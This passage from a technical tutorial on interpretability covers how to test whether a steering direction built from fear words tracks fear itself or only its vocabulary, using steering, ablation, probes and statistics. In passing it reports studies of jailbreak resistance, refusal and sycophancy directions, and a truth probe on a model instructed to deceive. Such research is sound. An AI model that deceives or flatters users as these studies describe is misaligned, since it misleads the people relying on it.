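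The "concept vectors" come from different heads, which Opiełka and colleagues chose because their outputs were similar for the same relation in any format. These vectors produced "sweet" from all three sources. Across tasks, though, they usually steered less strongly than function vectors built and used in the same format, and they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation.

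Neither kind of vector comes from seed words, but both results are relevant to testing vectors that do. The size of a steering effect doesn't show whether a direction represents a concept or is only a lexical proxy for it. For example, a direction might track fear well but fail to make a cheerful story frightening when used for steering.

The language result also suggests a test in which one could add a direction made from ten English fear words while the model writes a story in French. If English words such as "terror" start to appear in the French text, the direction is promoting its seed words. If the French story becomes frightening, the effect extends beyond English vocabulary, although steering may simply be making "peur" and "terreur" more likely as well.

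### A test with the seed words blocked

A better steering test would measure outcomes that don't require fear words. For example, the model could choose whether Ines, who has to get home after dark, takes the short path through the woods or the longer, well-lit road. It could also rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a ladder is to break, or plan a night walk, with the test counting the precautions in the plan. The order of the options and the direction of the scale should vary, so that a general tendency to answer "B" or give high numbers isn't mistaken for fear.

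Some of the outcomes should separate fear from anger. A frightened character who hears a burglar might hide, and an angry one might confront him. A direction that only makes the text more unpleasant wouldn't reliably make hiding more likely.

For outcomes that involve free writing, researchers can block the fear words. At every step they set the logits of the seeds, their variants and their synonyms to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. If the tokenizer splits "terrified" into "terr" and "ified", they should block "ified" only after "terr", so the model can still write "terrace". They should also block translations, since a multilingual model might switch to "peur", and apply the same block to the unsteered runs. Sun and colleagues' method of freezing logits is similar, but it still lets the model write the words.

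Blocking the seed words stops the model from writing "terrified" and then continuing from it, but steering can still work through related words such as "shadow" and "scream". A second run should therefore also block the few hundred tokens whose probability steering raises most. If the story is still frightening, it is less likely that steering only promotes a family of related words. If it isn't, the result is ambiguous, because nobody can write much of a frightening story without such words.

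One can also cancel the direct bonus exactly. When researchers add αd at layer 20, the final total is

final activation = activation at layer 20 + αd + what the later layers add.

Subtracting αd again after the last layer leaves only the effect that passes through those later layers. Steering the prompt but not the reply has a similar purpose. When Scherbakov and colleagues tested directions for safety concepts against jailbreaks, they steered only the last token of the prompt. The direct bonus therefore applied only to the first word of the reply, though that may be the word that matters for a refusal.

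The same experiment shows why comparing against random directions is essential. In Qwen3-8B, steering with the safety directions at the highest strength reduced a harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same length reduced it to 0.377, about a third of that drop. Any large enough push can disrupt a jailbreak, so only the difference between the two results depends on the direction.

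Random directions are a weak comparison for a seed-word direction, because most of them may have little effect on the model's output. Researchers should also build one direction from ten kitchen words and another from ten anger words, using the same method and vector length as for the seed-word direction.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | The effect consists of fear words in the output |
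| Fear words blocked | The model writes a fear word and continues from it |
| αd subtracted after the last layer | The direction adds directly to the logits of certain words |
| Random directions | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Kitchen-word direction | Any direction made from a word list has the same effect |
| Anger-word direction | The effect is unpleasantness in general |
| Several strengths | The effect appears only at one convenient setting |
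| Separate fluency score | The outcome changes because the text breaks down |

The test needs at least three strengths, such as 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 times the average length of an activation at that layer. The rise and fall in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis means a single strength could be on either side of a peak. The strongest setting can also be misleading. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, less than 2% of output was broken at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, the strength at which refusals fell to 5%, arousal steering broke 29% to 71% of replies. A broken reply doesn't count as a refusal, so it lowers the refusal rate without showing that the model complied.

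Combined scores hide this kind of failure. With a harmonic mean, a garbled but terrifying story that scores 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0.5 for fluency gets 1.0 overall, the same as a fluent, relevant story with almost no fear in it. Researchers should report the three scores separately and compare directions at steering strengths where fluency is about equal.

Here is an invented result for two seed-word directions that look equally good in ordinary steering:

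| Outcome | No steering | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged fear in stories, 0 to 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Judged fear with fear words blocked | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ines takes the longer, well-lit road | 40% | 42% | 65% |

Direction A mostly adds fear words. Direction B changes the stories without those words and also changes what Ines does. With 200 different scenes per condition, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 5 points, so A's effect on Ines's choice is indistinguishable from zero, while B's is clear.

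Direction B could still be a topic direction. In free writing, it might make a story frightening by setting it in a haunted house. The choice task makes this less likely because the scene is fixed, but a push towards horror fiction could still lead the model to choose as if something were in the woods. Some of the scenes should involve fears that are rare in horror fiction, such as whether to open a letter from the bank.

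## What removing the direction shows

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but it can't show that the model uses the direction when nobody interferes. To test that, researchers remove the direction and observe what the model stops doing, which tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour.

### Setting the score to zero

Removal, or ablation, subtracts an activation's component along d, where d has length one:

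h′ = h − (h·d)d.

After ablation, the score h′·d is zero, and the part of the activation at right angles to d is unchanged. Ablation changes an activation more when its score is further from zero, whereas steering adds the same vector to every activation.

Zero may not be a neutral score. Activations share a common offset, so neutral texts might score 5 on average and fearful texts 7. Removing the direction sets both to 0, a much larger change than the 2-point difference between them, and this could disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to fear. Researchers can instead set every score to the neutral average s, using h′ = h − (h·d − s)d.

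If a direction is built from the fear words' unembedding rows, setting its score to zero at the final layer lowers those words' average logit to that of an average token. An average token is very unlikely at any given point, so the fear words almost disappear from the text. The same would happen to ten unrelated words if the direction were built from their rows.

Removing a direction can suppress fear words even when the direction was built without them. *Centered Ablation* (2026) tests emotion directions built from stories that imply an emotion without naming it. At the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, removing the contrast-pair direction for "afraid" suppressed the tokens "Panic", "Fear" and "panic". The removal changed the model's first choice of next token at 16.4% of the positions tested in fear stories, but also at 11.6% in stories about happiness, sadness and anger. A drop in fear words therefore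 doesn't show that a direction tracks only those words, and removing the direction may disrupt predictions well beyond fear.

### A direction the model doesn't need

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a character locks the door whenever the second number is positive. Fearful texts have the activation (1, 2) and neutral texts have (−1, −2). The direction d = (0.8, 0.6) gives them scores of 2 and −2, so it separates them perfectly.

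| | Fearful text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (1, 2), locks the door | (−1, −2), doesn't lock it |
| d removed | (−0.6, 0.8), locks the door | (0.6, −0.8), doesn't lock it |
| 4d added | (4.2, 4.4), locks the door | (2.2, 0.4), locks the door |

Removing d doesn't change what the character does, because the model uses only the second number, which is still positive for one text and negative for the other. Adding 4d raises the neutral text's score to 2, the same as the fearful text's, and the character now locks the door. Adding d has this effect because d has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction the model uses. So d detects fear and can steer the character, but the model's behavior doesn't depend on it.

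This limitation applies to a steering result for a direction made from word lists. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) passed positive and negative words through a model one at a time and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets, so their vectors come from the layers rather than from a word table. In Gemma 3 4B, adding the vector at selected neurons (single entries of the activation) gave Hausa text the intended sentiment in 66% of 100 trials, compared with 17% for random neurons in the same layers.

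Laurent and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are causally relevant. Their experiment shows that adding to these neurons changes the output, but d in the example would pass the same test. They also compared the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones without matching the size of the added vector, which was probably larger at the selected neurons because those were chosen for separating positive from negative words.

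A 2026 forum post compares detection, steering and removal for the same directions. Its author, working independently, built contrast-pair directions and linear probes for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. According to the post, all the directions detected their behaviour, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer it. Removal had mixed results:

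| Model and behaviour | Removing the contrast-pair direction | Removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | reduced it | reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | raised it by 3 points | reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | reduced it | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | failed | failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that a contrast-pair direction can mix the behaviour with something that accompanies it, such as formality or sentence length. For Gemma 2, the author took out the largest axis of variation within the groups and rebuilt the direction. Removing the rebuilt direction lowered refusals by 17 points. A fear direction might similarly include the style of horror fiction.

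The post is weaker evidence than a full paper would be. It lists an AUROC of 0.49 for one Mistral direction, which contradicts the claim that all the directions detected their behaviour. Its rule for predicting which removals will work was right in all 22 cases, but the author chose the rule's threshold using those same cases. The post also treats removal as the only proof that a model uses a direction, but a model that stores the same information twice could fail that test even if it uses the direction.

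### What survives the removal

Researchers noticed this problem in older word embeddings, for a direction built much like a seed-word direction. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and removed it from the word2vec vectors of all words that aren't gendered by definition. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg checked how much gender information remained.

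Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the gender direction was removed, half male and half female, and had an algorithm sort the altered vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

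The arithmetic explains why so much remains. For two word vectors u and v, removing d changes their dot product to

u′·v′ = u·v − (u·d)(v·d).

Suppose "shadow" and "scream" have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the fear direction. Removing that direction lowers their cosine with each other only to 0.27.

Removing the seed-word direction d leaves √(1 − c²) of the distance between the average activations on fearful and neutral texts, where c is the cosine between d and the contrast-pair direction. With c = 0.3, 95% of the distance remains, and even with c = 0.9, 44% remains. Removing d may therefore leave nearly all the information the model uses to respond to fear.

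Training a new probe on the altered activations tests whether the information is still there after the direction is removed. Jiang (2026) did this in *Refit the Probe*, using small models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

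Jiang argues that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs the information, even if the model's performance collapses. Suppose an activation stores the same label twice, as (y, y), and the model reads only the first copy. Removing that copy ruins the model's answers, but a new probe can still read the label from the second.

A stricter method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no new probe beats chance. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering items, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%. The model had been using the information, but removing one direction had little effect because other directions also carried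 it.

Even this method can give a null result. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions. A new probe then performed close to chance, but the model still performed as well as before. The model may have stored the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

### Damage from any removal

Removing many directions harms a model regardless of what they encode, so the result needs a comparison. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used the repeated procedure to remove grammatical properties from BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

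| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did no harm. Removing information about grammatical relations did cause damage, but removing random directions caused most of the same damage.

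In a second control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels for the missing property and retrained the layers after the removal. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information as well.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted removal. They got clearer results with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, calculated as the class's average activation minus the average of the rest. For part of speech, this lowered accuracy to 86.9%, while removing 12 random directions left it at 94.1%. With two classes, fear and no fear, mean projection removes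 only the contrast-pair direction.

Removing a random direction as a control should visibly change the model's replies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a direction for a behaviour it calls derailing, using directions fitted on two separate halves of the data. Removing them reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, although it changed the wording of more than 40 replies each time. The model relied heavily on the fitted direction, but some replies still derailed without it.

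Random directions are an easy comparison to beat if activations hardly vary along them. Jiang also used random directions along which activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. The anger-word and kitchen-word directions from the steering test are also useful comparisons for a seed-word direction.

Behaviour needs to be measured directly, because a fall in the projection score does not show how much behaviour has changed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that influenced the probe, the model's answer or both. Removing 16 features that influenced both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones.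 Yet the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones.

### Removing the direction away from the words

Researchers can also remove a direction only at chosen tokens, to see whether the model uses it at positions without keywords. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this for a sentiment direction learned from template movie reviews. They tested it on real reviews that contained a comma and that the model Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

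A comma expresses no sentiment, so the direction does more than respond to sentiment words where they occur. But the reviews contained sentiment words, and attention may have carried "great" or "awful" forward to the comma. Tigges and colleagues also trained the direction to change the model's output, so the model's reliance on it is less surprising than it would be for a direction made from a word list.

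The equivalent test for fear would remove the direction throughout texts that contain no fear words. The footsteps passage has no keyword for attention to carry forward, although it may contain related words.

### What the outcomes mean for fear words

A removal test for fear should measure both how often the model writes the seed words and a choice that doesn't need them, such as whether Ines takes the well-lit road. It should measure that choice in frightening and calm scenes. Suppose Ines takes the well-lit road in 70% of frightening scenes and 40% of calm ones, a difference of 30 points. If removing the direction changes these figures to 45% and 40%, the direction carried most of the effect of fear on her choice. If they become 50% and 20%, the difference is still 30 points, and the removal has only made her less likely to take that road in both kinds of scene.

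If removing the direction makes the model write fewer seed words but Ines chooses as before, the result supports the direction having a role in word choice. It doesn't exclude a wider role, because the model may have another copy of the information that guides her choice. If fear also stops affecting her choice, the direction has a wider role, as long as removing the anger-word or kitchen-word direction doesn't have the same effect. That role could still involve danger as a topic or unpleasantness in general.

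If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may not use it, but it's also possible that the model encodes the concept redundantly in other directions or that the direction was removed at the wrong layer. To check for redundancy, researchers can train a new probe on keyword-free texts after the removal. If the probe still detects fear, the model may be using what remains. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends using separate probes to check that the target property is gone and that other properties are intact. Later layers may also rebuild what was removed at an earlier layer, so it's worth repeating the test with the direction removed at every layer.

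Testing at the wrong layer is a particular risk for directions taken from a word table. If scores at layer 20 vary no more along the seed-word direction than along a random one, removing the seed-word direction takes away almost nothing. Jiang interprets single-direction removals only when the activations' component along the direction has at least three times the energy (squared size) of their component along random directions.

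The best layer for detection may be the wrong one for removal. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained to track bracket nesting depth, Jiang's probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. Researchers should therefore test several layers, using a version of the seed-word direction suited to each, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

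## Which results tell the accounts apart

A direction built from fear words will probably pass some of these tests and fail others, and to interpret mixed results we need to know what each account predicts. In the table, rows that compare two sets of texts give the AUROC, where "high" means well above 0.5 and "chance" means about 0.5.

| Test | Seed tokens | Word family | Topic | Next words | Concept |
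|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelled texts, fearful against other | high | high | high | high | high |
| Words closest to the direction in the word table | fear words | fear words | fear words | fear words | fear words |
| Cosine with an ordinary contrast-pair direction | raised | raised | raised | raised | raised |
| Count of seed words after steering | rises | rises | rises | rises | rises |
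| Keyword-free fearful texts against neutral twins | chance | chance or slightly above | chance | high | high |
| The same, where a fear word is equally likely next | chance | chance or slightly above | chance | chance | above chance |
| Keyword-laden texts against neutral texts | high | high | chance | mostly chance | chance |
| Fearless texts on frightening subjects, without seed words, against neutral texts | chance | high | high | high | chance |
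| Prompts that call for a fear word when nobody is afraid, against neutral prompts | chance | chance | chance | high | chance |
| Steered choices that need no fear words | little change | little change | may change | little change | may change |

Four of these tests do little to tell the accounts apart, because every account predicts the same result. Ordinary fearful texts contain fear words, frightening subjects and fear, so a direction that tracks any of the three would respond to them. The list of words closest to the direction is computed without any text, so it depends only on the seeds. A contrast-pair direction from ordinary texts mixes fear with its vocabulary, and a seed-word direction can resemble it by matching either part. Steering with the seed-word direction raises the seed words' odds arithmetically, whichever account is right.

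A pass-or-fail test splits the five accounts into two groups, so two tests can separate at most four accounts, and separating all five takes at least three. In principle, three are enough, because each account predicts a different combination of results on keyword-laden texts, fearless texts on frightening subjects, and prompts that call for a fear word. But the concept account predicts chance scores on all three, and a direction that responds to nothing would also score at chance. At least one test must therefore require a high score, as the neutral twins do.

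### How much a result should count

A direction that follows fear words will sometimes pass the keyword-free test by luck, and one that tracks fear will sometimes fail it. The likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. In medicine, as *Likelihood ratios* explains, the two hypotheses are that the patient has the disease and that they don't.

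Here is an invented example, which compares a direction that tracks fear with one that follows the seed words and their relatives:

| Test | Chance of passing if it tracks fear | Chance of passing if it follows fear words | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects fear in ordinary texts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Detects fear in keyword-free texts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |
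| Rejects keyword-laden texts | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.33 |

The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, a form of Bayes' rule given in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*. If we start with odds of 1 to 4 that the direction tracks fear (a 20% probability), a pass on ordinary texts raises the probability to 21%. A pass on keyword-free texts alone would raise it to 50%, and rejecting keyword-laden texts alone would raise it to 64%. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of plant disease tests, gives a rule of thumb that ratios of 2 to 5 are small shifts, 5 to 10 moderate and above 10 large.

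Failing on ordinary texts halves the odds that the direction tracks the concept rather than its keywords, while passing changes them little. The test is therefore useful as a preliminary check.

A ratio also applies only to the two hypotheses it compares. A direction that tracks topic should reject keyword-laden texts about as often as one that tracks fear, so the ratio drops from 7 to about 1 when the fear account is compared with the topic account.

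Researchers could base the probabilities partly on data. At the embedding layer, a seed-word direction can only follow words, so they could build directions for forty concepts, run the tests at that layer and count how many pass. The count would give a rough estimate of how often a direction that follows words passes, although such directions may behave differently at layer 20.

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

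Multiplying the three ratios for a pass gives about 30, which would raise the 20% to 88%. Multiplying them is correct only if the tests are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. *Honey authenticity*, which discusses how to combine laboratory findings about suspect honey, makes the same point and suggests the cautious rule of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings.

Suppose one language model wrote both sets of keyword-free texts and tended to use shorter sentences in the fearful ones. A direction that follows fear words passes the first set 20% of the time. If it passed because of the short sentences, it might pass the second set 70% of the time. A direction that tracks fear might pass the second set 90% of the time after passing the first. The ratio for the second pass is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the ratio for both passes together is about 5 instead of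 16.

Choosing the layer after seeing the results weakens the evidence more. At one layer fixed in advance, the direction that follows fear words passes both the keyword-free and the keyword-laden test with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, against 0.56 for the direction that tracks fear, a ratio of 28. If researchers instead reported whichever of 32 layers passed both tests, and the layers were independent, the direction that follows words would succeed 48% of the time and the ratio would fall to about 2. If the layers are correlated, they may be equivalent to about five independent attempts, which would still reduce the ratio to about 10.

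Using the same language model to label the texts and rate the steered stories causes a similar problem. If the model counts any mention of fear as fear, its mistake helps a lexical proxy in both tests. The rubric in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately gives credit for a concept even where it doesn't belong or appears only in a list. That is reasonable for measuring whether steering inserts a concept, but a direction that scatters fear words through a recipe could score well.

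Sharing neutral texts can have the opposite effect. If those texts happen to score high, the keyword-free test becomes harder to pass and the keyword-laden test becomes easier.

### A protocol for the fear direction

Researchers should fix the direction, the scoring method and the pass marks in advance. They then run the steps in this order, because a failure at an early step changes how to interpret the later ones.

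| Step | What to do | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive control | At every layer, compare sentences that openly say someone is afraid with similar neutral sentences. | The direction doesn't work at that layer. It may still work elsewhere or after translation to that layer. |
| 2. Layer choice | Choose one layer on a small development set whose topics don't appear in the final test. | If the best layer changes from one half of the set to the other, a result at any one layer may be luck. |
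| 3a. Keyword-free texts | Compare fearful texts without fear words with their neutral twins. | The score depends on fear words at this layer, provided a trained direction passes on the same texts. |
| 3b. Keyword-laden texts | Compare fearless texts that contain fear words with matched texts that don't. | The score responds to something besides fear. It may still respond to fear as well. |
| 3c. Topic and next-word texts | Add fearless texts on frightening subjects, and prompts that call for a fear word. | The score follows the subject, related words or expected words at least in part. |
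| 4. Baselines | Score the same texts with word counts and with the direction applied to uncontextualised embeddings. | If the direction doesn't beat them, vocabulary is enough to explain its success. |
| 5. Comparison directions | Test contrast-pair, anger-word and kitchen-word directions, and fear directions from other seeds. | If the anger-word direction does equally well, the score may reflect unpleasantness. If other fear lists do much worse, the result depends on the list. |
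| 6. Steering | Measure choices and stories with the fear words blocked, at several strengths. | The direction didn't change these outcomes at this layer and strength. It may still detect fear. |

Choosing the layer with the best score on openly fearful sentences would favour the bottom of the model, where the direction can only be a lexical proxy. Those sentences contain the seed words, so a direction from the embedding table separates them almost perfectly before the first layer. They can rule layers out, but the final choice needs a development set with all four groups of the two-by-two design. Researchers could choose the layer that best ranks fearful texts without fear words above fearless texts with them.

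Interpreting step 3a also requires the contrast-pair direction from step 5. If that direction fails on the keyword-free texts too, the texts may be unclear, or the model may not represent their fear along any single direction. The seed-word direction's failure then isn't evidence about its seeds. The contrast-pair direction must come from texts on different topics from the keyword-free ones, or it could separate those texts by topic rather than by fear.

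The topics need to vary. Keeman chose six kinds of situation because, with three or fewer, a measure that responds to financial betrayal could be mistaken for one that responds to an emotion.

A failed test also doesn't rule out directions nobody tested. Ma and colleagues found that all their candidate reasoning features failed, but they add that such features might mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, or that the information might be spread over many features. Likewise, if a direction built from ten fear words fails, the model may still represent fear in some other way.

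### How many texts

For a difference between average scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items. A projection score doesn't vary between runs, so for twin texts the formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²,

where n is the number of pairs, s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, and δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

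In the earlier two-by-two example, scores had a standard deviation of 0.05. If twins' scores correlate at 0.5, s is also 0.05, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 50 pairs. Without pairing, it would take about 100 texts in each group.

These numbers assume independent pairs, but two stories about caves have more in common than a story about a cave and one about a bank. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of pairs by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation between pairs on the same topic. With ρ = 0.2, 100 pairs are equivalent to about 36 independent pairs if they are spread over 10 topics, and about 83 if they are spread over 50. Adding new topics therefore helps more than adding stories about the same ones.

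Allowing for shared topics can greatly increase the standard error. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error about tripled after allowing for the shared passages. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for estimating this correction at about 50 topics. Keeman's six situations can reveal a direction that responds to only one of them, but they are too few for a reliable confidence interval that allows for topic.

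Small sets can also have little chance of detecting a subtle difference. Keeman's earlier set had four vignettes for each combination of emotion and situation, so a gap in cosine similarity had to be at least 0.009 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Keeman observed gaps of 0.001 to 0.005.

Miller's formula covers averages, not AUROCs. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals around an AUROC of 0.75, assuming independent texts:

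| Texts on each side | Interval |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

If a seed-word direction reaches 0.75 and the uncontextualised baseline reaches 0.70, 100 texts per side may be too few to distinguish them. Computing the difference on the same texts helps, because a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

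Some results are counts, such as how many of 20 "Cape Fear" sentences score below the threshold. Researchers usually use a bell-curve approximation to put error bars on such counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that these error bars were too narrow, with or without an adjustment for clusters. For independent items, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If all 20 sentences score below the threshold, the bell-curve approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

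The protocol also involves many comparisons, so some will look significant by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every comparison the researchers ran, including any they might not report.

### Resampling by topic and by seed

An interval that accounts only for the choice of texts omits variation from the choice of seed words. A bootstrap can include both. It draws new samples from the existing texts and seed words with replacement, recomputes the result each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

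A dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so before d is scaled to length one, a text's score is the average of its dot products with the seeds, minus a background term. The data therefore form a grid with texts as rows and seeds as columns. Cells in the same row share a text and cells in the same column share a seed, so the cells aren't independent.

Owen and Eckles (2011) analyse grids like this in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*. Treating every cell as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. In a set of about 100 million film ratings, it would understate the part of the uncertainty due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000. No resampling method is exactly right for such data, but resampling rows and columns separately tends to overstate the uncertainty only mildly.

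For the fear direction, each round would go as follows:

1. Draw topics with replacement, and keep all the texts on each topic together, including the four versions of each scene.
2. Draw ten seeds with replacement and rebuild the direction, including its scaling.
3. Recompute every AUROC and effect, and the differences from the baselines and comparison directions.

If a round draws the cave topic twice and the seed "dread" three times, their combination counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the same procedure for experiments in which many participants respond to the same words. Two thousand rounds are usually enough, and the activations only have to be computed once.

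Owen and Eckles deal with averages. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method also works for a wider class of statistics, which should include the AUROC. But the proof holds only as the numbers of rows and columns grow large, and ten seeds is a small number. Drawing ten seeds with repeats allowed also gives only six or seven different words on average, so the rebuilt directions are noisier than the original. With a pool of thirty fear words, researchers can instead draw a new list of ten without repeats each time.

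Running the bootstrap in stages also helps show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the interval for an AUROC is 0.72 to 0.80 when only the texts vary, 0.69 to 0.83 when whole topics vary, and 0.55 to 0.88 when the seeds vary as well. Writing more texts would then barely narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from the choice of seed words.

### When the results disagree

If the direction detects fear in keyword-free texts but also responds to fear words in fearless texts, it is probably a mixture, because none of the five columns in the table predicts both results at full strength. Suppose fear raises the score by 0.08, a fear word raises it by 0.12, the two effects add up, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05. The AUROC for keyword-free fearful texts against neutral ones is then 0.87, which would look like success on its own, but fearful texts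 without fear words outrank fearless texts with them only 29% of the time.

If the uncontextualised baseline also separates the keyword-free texts, the direction may respond only to a wide family of words and not to fear itself. If it doesn't, researchers can leave the seed tokens out of the average. If that cut the effect of a fear word from 0.12 to 0.02, the 29% would rise to 80%, and most of the problem would be in how they combined the token scores. Without such a drop, the direction is still usable for comparing texts that all lack fear words, but it can't fairly compare a writer who names fear directly with one who only describes footsteps.

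A direction might instead pass every reading test but fail to steer the model. This is common enough that it shouldn't count heavily against the reading result. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In a demonstration on the same model, adding a contrast-pair vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

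Billa found that steering works best at layers where the unembedding table, applied directly to the activations, already picks out the right answer. Across 24 sets of prompts in five models, how well the table did this correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both, and without them it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. Every outcome was a single token, so the experiments measure word choice. A direction made from unembedding rows by construction favours its own words at the output, so meeting Billa's condition wouldn't show that it tracks fear.

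Steering may have little effect because the outcome is already likely without it. In one of Billa's cases, the vector correctly promoted "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, and steering barely changed it. A fear direction can't raise the rate much if Ines already takes the well-lit road 95% of the time. If steering still has no effect after researchers try other layers, strengths and outcomes, they can say that the direction detects fear but that they have no evidence it influences what the model does.

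A direction that mainly promotes words should show the opposite pattern, where steering works but reading fails. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that sparse-autoencoder features rarely both detect a set of tokens and promote them. One feature never responded most strongly to the hair-related tokens it promoted, yet steering with it produced text about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". A fear direction that makes stories frightening but scores keyword-free texts at chance may also be mainly promoting words. If blocking the fear words and cancelling the direct bonus remove the steering effect, this explanation is probably right.

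If the steering effect survives those controls, the reading test may have failed because of noise. Suppose fear shifts activations by 2 along an axis on which texts otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. The seed-word direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that axis, and the rest of it lies along an axis unrelated to fear, on which texts have a standard deviation of 10. Adding the direction still pushes the model towards fear, but as a detector it has an AUROC of only 0.53, because the unrelated variation is much larger than the shift that fear causes.

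This explanation is easy to test without labelled fearful texts. Researchers can estimate the covariance matrix C from neutral text and score with C⁻¹d instead of d, the same correction a linear probe makes. This raises the AUROC to 0.92 in the example. They should then retest the keyword-laden texts, because the reweighted direction may also respond more strongly to fear words.
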